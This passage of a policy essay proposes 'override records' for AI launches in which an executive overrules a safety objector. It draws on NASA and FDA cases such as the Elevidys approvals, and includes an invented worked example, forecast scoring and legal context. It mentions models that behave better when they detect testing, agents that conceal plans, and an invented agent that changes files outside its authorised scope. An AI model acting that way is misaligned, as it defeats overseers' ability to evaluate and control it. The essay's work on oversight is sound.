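Peter Marks, who led the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled reviewers twice on Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne. Elevidys uses a virus to carry the gene for a shortened form of dystrophin into the muscles. In an early randomised trial, treated boys did no better overall than those given a placebo, although the four- and five-year-olds seemed to improve. In June 2023 Marks gave Elevidys accelerated approval for children of those ages who could still walk. He considered the shortened protein reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while the reviewers thought the data did not establish that link.

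A larger trial was already under way, and Marks could expect results within months. That made the first override easier to defend, since he might soon learn if it was a mistake. But Elevidys is a single infusion that doctors cannot reverse, so better evidence would come too late for the children who had already received it.

In October 2023 Sarepta announced that the trial had missed its main end point, a score of how well the boys could move. The treated boys scored slightly better on average, but chance could easily explain the difference. They also did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could get up from the floor. In June 2024, although his reviewers again disagreed, Marks relied partly on those measures to extend the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

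Researchers choose a main end point before a trial so that they cannot pick whichever result looks best afterwards. A useless treatment with a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of five independent measures has a 23% chance of appearing to work on at least one. The secondary results for Elevidys were related and mostly pointed the same way, so they provided some evidence. But Marks was now overruling reviewers after the result that should have settled the dispute had gone against him, and he was extending the treatment to patients that trial had not included.

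In March and June 2025 Sarepta reported that two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. A third patient, an adult, died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. In November 2025 the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added a warning about liver damage, using its most serious kind of warning.

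The reviewers had mainly disputed whether Elevidys worked, and doctors already knew that it could injure the liver, so these deaths alone do not show that Marks should have listened. A small risk of death may be worth taking for a treatment that keeps a boy walking for years, but it is much harder to justify without good evidence of a benefit, and that evidence was weakest for patients who could no longer walk. This is the better criticism of his decision, and a reader of the 2024 memoranda could have made it before anyone died. No one could have known from the memoranda how many patients would die, so it would be unfair to judge Marks as though he had known.

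### How these cases differ from AI launches

These disputes were easier to judge than most disputes about AI because the two sides largely agreed on what to measure. NASA's engineers could weigh foam and count marks on a heat shield. Sarepta and the FDA had a movement score that researchers had chosen in advance. An evaluator who suspects that an AI agent is concealing its plans may have no such measure. Unlike a heat shield, a model that can tell when it is being tested may also behave better during the test than it will with customers.

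NASA also knew that trapped gas had cracked the Avcoat, so it could predict what a different path would do. AI developers often cannot explain why a model oversteps its authority, which makes it harder to predict whether new training will stop the behavior. They also keep changing their products, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so later results may be weak evidence about the version that caused the dispute.

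The biggest difference between these cases and those at AI companies is that the agencies made the dissent public. NASA named its dissenters within days of the vote, and the FDA released arguments that embarrassed its leaders. Neither agency is fully open, as the redacted heat-shield report shows. But nobody outside Google can read the analysis that its leaders saw before they approved Bard, and the public knows of the warnings about monitoring at OpenAI only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Griffin, Woodcock and Marks also worked for public agencies and did not run companies that would profit from their decisions. The profit motive gives an AI executive more reason to keep an override private and gives outsiders more reason to want to read it.

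AI companies have one advantage, which is that they could use an agent's logs to test an evaluator's prediction within days. NASA had to wait more than three years between flights to learn whether it had understood the heat shield, and Sarepta's trials took years.

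## What an override record should contain

NASA's flight certificate and the FDA's memoranda helped later readers because officials had written down both the objection and the answer before anyone knew the outcome. An AI company could do the same with an override record, a two- or three-page document that it completes before a launch and cannot change afterwards. Nobody would then have to rely on memory for what the objector said or what the executive believed.

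### The fields and the disputes they settle

The record should begin with the objection in the objector's own words. Without them, people argue afterwards about what she claimed, as they have about the testers' unease over the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outsiders also can't tell whether the leaders who approved Google's Bard read the reviewers' view that it wasn't ready. She should also write what would satisfy her, so that later readers can tell whether a change to the product did.

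Each side then lists the evidence it had and the tests nobody had run, with the reason for skipping them. This helps answer the accusation that the company should have known. For example, when heat-shield material cracked in a NASA laboratory test in 2019, a note might have shown whether the engineers judged the cracking harmless or never considered it.

Both sides should also record the probability they assign to a defined harm occurring by a fixed date. Without a figure from Michael Griffin, nobody can say how far apart he and NASA's engineers were on the risk from the shuttle's foam. Written figures also make it harder to misremember what each side predicted.

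The record should also describe the downsides of delay and the possible harm, including harm to people outside the company. When two employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring, an estimate of the possible damage would have shown whether the executives considered it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes an October letter in which twenty House Democrats pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier congressional letter in August.

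The same dispute shows why a record should list the alternatives, such as improving monitoring while the tests continue. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it. Engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for, so the replay doesn't prove that a monitor built earlier would have worked. But a record from the spring could have shown whether anyone had considered building one.

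The executive then states the reason for overruling the objection. If there are several reasons, each should have its own entry, as in the FDA's documents on eteplirsen, so that a reader can reject one and still assess the others.

The record should next state the conditions of the launch and the findings that would reverse it. If the two sides don't agree on those findings in advance, each can interpret later evidence to suit itself. An executive can still ignore the findings, but then has to explain why.

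The record should name the person who decided and that person's interest in the launch, such as shares or a bonus. More than a year after the GPT-4o update, the public still does not know who approved it. Knowing the decider's interest helps a reviewer choose which estimates to check most carefully, though the interest doesn't prove bias.

Finally, the record needs a timestamp that exposes later edits. A program can compute a short string of characters, called a cryptographic hash, from the finished file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. The company gives the string to an outside assessor on the day of the decision. The assessor learns nothing about the contents, but anyone who later receives the file can compute the string again and check that it matches. The assessor should accept only one string for each decision, so that the company can't prepare two versions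 and keep the more flattering one.

### A completed record

One example is the worked case of the agent that strayed outside its authorised scope, with the harm set at $15 million. At that figure, the six-week delay costs more than it is worth, but restricting the agent to reading files is still worthwhile. The executive restricts the agent, then overrules the evaluator, who still wants the delay. All the details are invented.

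| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | "The agent changes files nobody asked it to touch, and we don't know why. Read-only access won't stop it from opening or sending private files. I want six weeks to find the cause." The evaluator confirms on January 11, 2027, that her objection stands. |
| Evidence available | Both sides have the test logs. The evaluator has watched the agent at work. The executive has the record of her earlier objections. |
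| Evidence missing | Nobody knows the cause. Nobody has tested the read-only version in long sessions, which would take three weeks. |
| Defined harm | By April 18, 2027, 90 days after launch, the agent has acted outside its scope and damaged or disclosed the files of at least 100 customers. |
| Probability for the agent as planned | Evaluator 40%, executive 14% |
| Probability for the read-only agent | Evaluator 24%, executive 8% |
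| Forecast of a smaller event | The read-only agent leaves its scope in one of every 200 tasks (evaluator) or one in 2,000 (executive). |
| Costs | Delay: $2 million. Read-only restriction: $0.5 million. Harm: $15 million, of which $10 million would fall on customers and other people. |
| Alternatives | Launch as planned, launch read-only, or delay six weeks |
| Ground for overruling | At a 14% risk, the restriction is worth its cost and the full delay is not. |
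| Conditions | The agent stays read-only until a new safety review. Staff log every task. |
| Trigger for reversal | If the agent leaves its scope three times in its first 1,000 tasks, the company suspends it. |
| Decider and interest | The chief executive, who owns shares and has announced the launch date |
| Timestamp | January 11, 2027, 17:00. An outside assessor holds the hash. |

The delay would prevent 70% of the harm, and the restriction would prevent 40%. A reader can check the choice by adding each option's cost to the expected harm that would remain.

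| Option | Expected loss at the executive's 14% | Expected loss at the evaluator's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch as planned | $2.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Launch read-only | $1.8 million | $4.1 million |
| Delay six weeks | $2.6 million | $3.8 million |

Both people are therefore consistent, and they disagree about the probability of harm. Delaying is the better choice when that probability exceeds one in three. Even a reviewer who gave the two estimates equal weight would put it at 27% and support the executive.

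The trigger can show fairly quickly whose forecast of the smaller event is closer. Assuming the tasks are independent, the chance that the agent leaves its scope at least three times in 1,000 tasks is 88% if the evaluator's estimate of how often this happens is right, and 1.4% if the executive's is.

### Four verdicts on the same launch

Suppose an executive at another company faces the same objection and writes only that earlier launches went well and that the company has already announced the date. This executive launches the agent with full access to files. Either company's launch can end well or badly.

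| | No serious harm by April 18 | Serious harm by April 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed record | A good decision with the expected result | A good decision with bad luck. The company compensates its customers and revises its estimate of the risk. |
| Two-line note | A poor decision with good luck. The company should correct the executive as it would after an accident. | A poor decision. The company compensates its customers, but the flaw was already visible on launch day. |

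The outcome changes what the company owes and what it learns. If the reviewer first gave the two estimates equal weight, serious harm from the read-only agent raises the probability that the evaluator's figure is right from 50% to 75%. The risk for the next similar agent is then about 33%, almost exactly the level at which a delay becomes worthwhile. A launch without harm lowers the probability that her figure is right only to 45%.

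After the outcome, investigators may discover that the record was false. If they find that the executive had seen a test result and left it out, the record with that result added no longer supports a favourable verdict. Without such a discovery, the reviewer should give the same rating she would have given before the outcome was known.

An override recorded in a two-line note and followed by a safe launch needs the most attention, because nobody is likely to investigate it. The executive may even cite the launch the next time someone objects.

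### Reviewing records without knowing the outcome

A record is easiest to review in the week of the launch, because nobody knows the outcome yet and it doesn't have to be hidden from the reviewer. The reviewer, who should not work on the product, checks whether the ground for the override answers the objection and whether the figures support the choice. She then files her rating where the company cannot change it.

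If a company reviews its decisions after the outcomes are known, it has to hide those outcomes from the reviewers and choose the records carefully. Suppose it overruled 40 objections last year, and three of the launches that followed caused serious harm. An assistant takes those three records and nine others chosen at random, removes everything written after the decision, and disguises the product names. The reviewers know that some of the twelve launches ended badly, but not which ones.

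Suppose they find poor reasoning in two of the three harmful cases and three of the nine harmless ones. If the company looked only at the harmful cases, it would think that two-thirds of its overrides were poorly reasoned. But if a third of all 37 harmless overrides were poorly reasoned, the total is about 14 out of 40, or 36%, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. About 12 of those 14 caused no harm, so a company that investigated only harmful cases would have missed most of its bad decisions.

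The company should also record the objections it heeds, with the same forecasts and costs, so that its board can see an executive's needless delays as well as reckless overrides. These records should include what engineers found during the delay. If they discover that the agent misreads certain folder names, the evaluator was right about a fault, though they still can't know how much harm it would have done. If they find nothing in six weeks, the evaluator's next request for a delay on similar evidence deserves more scrutiny.

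### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how accurate a set of probability forecasts was. It is the average of the squared differences between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the read-only agent causes no serious harm, the executive's 8% scores 0.08², or 0.006, and the evaluator's 24% scores 0.058. If it does cause harm, the executive scores 0.92², or 0.846, and the evaluator 0.578. The executive does better after a safe launch and the evaluator after a harmful one, so a single launch is little evidence of who forecasts well.

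Suppose they make the same forecasts for ten similar launches.

| Launches that cause serious harm | Executive's Brier score | Evaluator's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.174 | 0.162 |

The Brier score encourages honesty, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, but the incentive is very weak when harm is rare. If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who always says 1% will average 0.0099 in the long run, and one who always says zero will average 0.0100 (lower is better). No AI company will make enough launches to tell them apart, and one additional accident can reverse their ranking. The second forecaster would also have a perfect score until the first disaster.

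Companies should score forecasts of frequent events, such as how often the agent leaves its scope, and treat scores for disaster forecasts as nearly worthless. They also can't score a forecast about a launch they delayed. A good score doesn't show that an executive judges well which risks are worth taking, since someone could correctly forecast a 14% chance of disaster and still be wrong to accept it.

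### What companies and laws require

The documents AI companies already produce mostly present the case for launching. A system card, published with a new model, describes the model's tests and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the dangers from its models. Readers of these documents usually can't tell whether an employee objected to a launch.

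An override record should include whether any internal experts disagreed. In OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, readers could examine OpenAI's reading of the framework because it had explained that reading in the safety report released with the model. But in its statement to Nolan, OpenAI also cited the judgment of internal experts without saying whether any of them had disagreed.

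California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. According to Nolan, it covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it is honest about the change.

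SB 53 also requires large developers to let certain safety staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously within the company. The developer must give the employee monthly updates and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. This channel comes closest to preserving an overruled objection, but only if the employee uses it, and the company doesn't have to publish the exchange.

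The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more of the fields in an override record. For the most capable models, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk, describes the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains how they decided to proceed. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these three sets of rules appears to specifically require a company to keep an overruled objection or show it to outsiders.

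Outside assessors could partly fill this gap. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms under which a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

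Under those terms, Apollo might hear about an overruled objection and be unable to publish it. A timestamped record would let Apollo establish what happened without relying on an employee's word. Anthropic has gone further in one respect. In October it announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access" to its systems and that its employees should share information with them, except in categories such as model designs, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

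### When a careful record becomes evidence in court

Lawyers can use a record against the company that wrote it. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, studied this with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each person considered a car accident, and the versions differed in whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand. Even a sound cost-benefit analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, and systematic analyses of this kind made them more likely.

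Manufacturers that put a higher value on human life in their analyses also faced larger awards, apparently because jurors used that value as a starting point. An override record that counts the harm to strangers in full will contain a larger figure than one that counts only the company's own losses, so a more thorough company could have to pay more.

Real juries have also reacted this way. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over severe burns to passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of changing the design. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the experimental result unsurprising, given the public's outrage on learning that Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to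 each Pinto.

The experiments may exaggerate the danger, because each participant judged a written scenario alone, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* criticised a later book of mock-jury research to which Viscusi contributed, accusing it in the subtitle of "Avoidance, Error and Overreaching". Viscusi's later experiments also suggest that the danger varies. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that the size of awards depended on how the company presented its analysis. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges were less prone than jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk. Jurors made especially large errors about unlikely but very costly accidents, the kind that many AI objections concern.

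Keeping no record doesn't protect a company from being sued either. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of it. A good record could test the first claim, which the state made knowing the outcome. It could also help show whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, which are different faults.

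The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The state sued without seeing everything it had asked for. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

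Even so, Viscusi's findings give companies a good reason not to write down figures that a plaintiff could read aloud in court. If lawmakers leave the choice to companies, many will keep vague records or none. A law could require a record for every serious objection, so that having one wouldn't make a company look unusually calculating. It could also bar plaintiffs from using the existence of an analysis as proof of recklessness, while still letting them attack its contents.

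### Records that justify a decision already made

An executive who has already decided to launch can fill in every field without learning anything, and the completed form then makes the decision look more careful than it was. It helps to have the objector write her own part and to timestamp her evidence and forecast before the meeting where the executive decides. The executive can still make up a convenient probability, but must record it next to hers and accept a trigger that could prove it wrong.

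A reviewer can also compare records to see whether an executive is considering objections properly. Suppose one objection in ten deserves a delay or a change to the product. An executive who considered each objection properly would have only a 4% chance of seeing 30 without finding one that deserved either. If 30 completed records show no delays or changes, the executive has probably been filling in the form without considering the objections, unless they were unusually weak.

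An uncertain probability can still be useful, and the record can give it as a range if a single figure like 14% would make a guess look like a measurement. In the completed example, the read-only launch is the best choice for any probability between about 8% and 33%, so the executive doesn't have to defend 14% exactly. Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the uncertainty, and two people could then agree that a risk is "low" when one means 1% and the other 20%.

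For a possible catastrophe, even a probability range may be pure guesswork. The executive should then write that nobody can estimate the probability, and explain the decision without an estimate. A made-up figure such as one in a million would be worse than a blank, because later readers might think someone had calculated it.

### Staff who are afraid to sign

An override record works only if people are willing to record their objections, and an objector may fear being fired for signing one. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, has made that fear more plausible.

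According to Hindustan Times, the three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. In September the company's security team, investigating a suspected leak, asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

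On October 8 the researchers published their letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies. They warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors and not to use the dismissals as a "pretext for stepping away from those partnerships" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Balesni said separately that the researchers had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

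OpenAI denied this the next day. It said its investigation into how the researchers handled sensitive information had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. In a statement published by Financial Express, it added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

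Outsiders can't tell who is right, partly because so little was written down. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong, and that "nothing was put in writing". He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI has not published its evidence for the further breach it mentioned, and the disappearing messages may have removed evidence that would have helped one side.

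The dismissals could discourage objections even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid of raising safety concerns, though he is a party to the dispute and was describing what others had told him. Even employees who don't think OpenAI punished dissent can still become cautious if they aren't sure what they may discuss and with whom.

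A company can reduce that fear by letting an outside assessor hold the objector's name while the executive sees only the objection. This protects her less in a small team, where colleagues may recognise her from the test she describes. The company should also state in advance which outsiders may read the record, so nobody has to guess whether showing it to them breaches trust. The executive should always sign the record, because the person who accepts a risk on behalf of others has less claim to anonymity than the person who warned about it.

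A signed objection can protect an employee as well as expose her to retaliation. If the company later dismisses her, the dated record proves what she objected to and when, though it doesn't prove that she was dismissed for objecting. Records could also help an honest employer. If accused of punishing dissent, it could let an independent reviewer check whether employees who signed objections left more often, or were promoted less often, than similar colleagues who hadn't.
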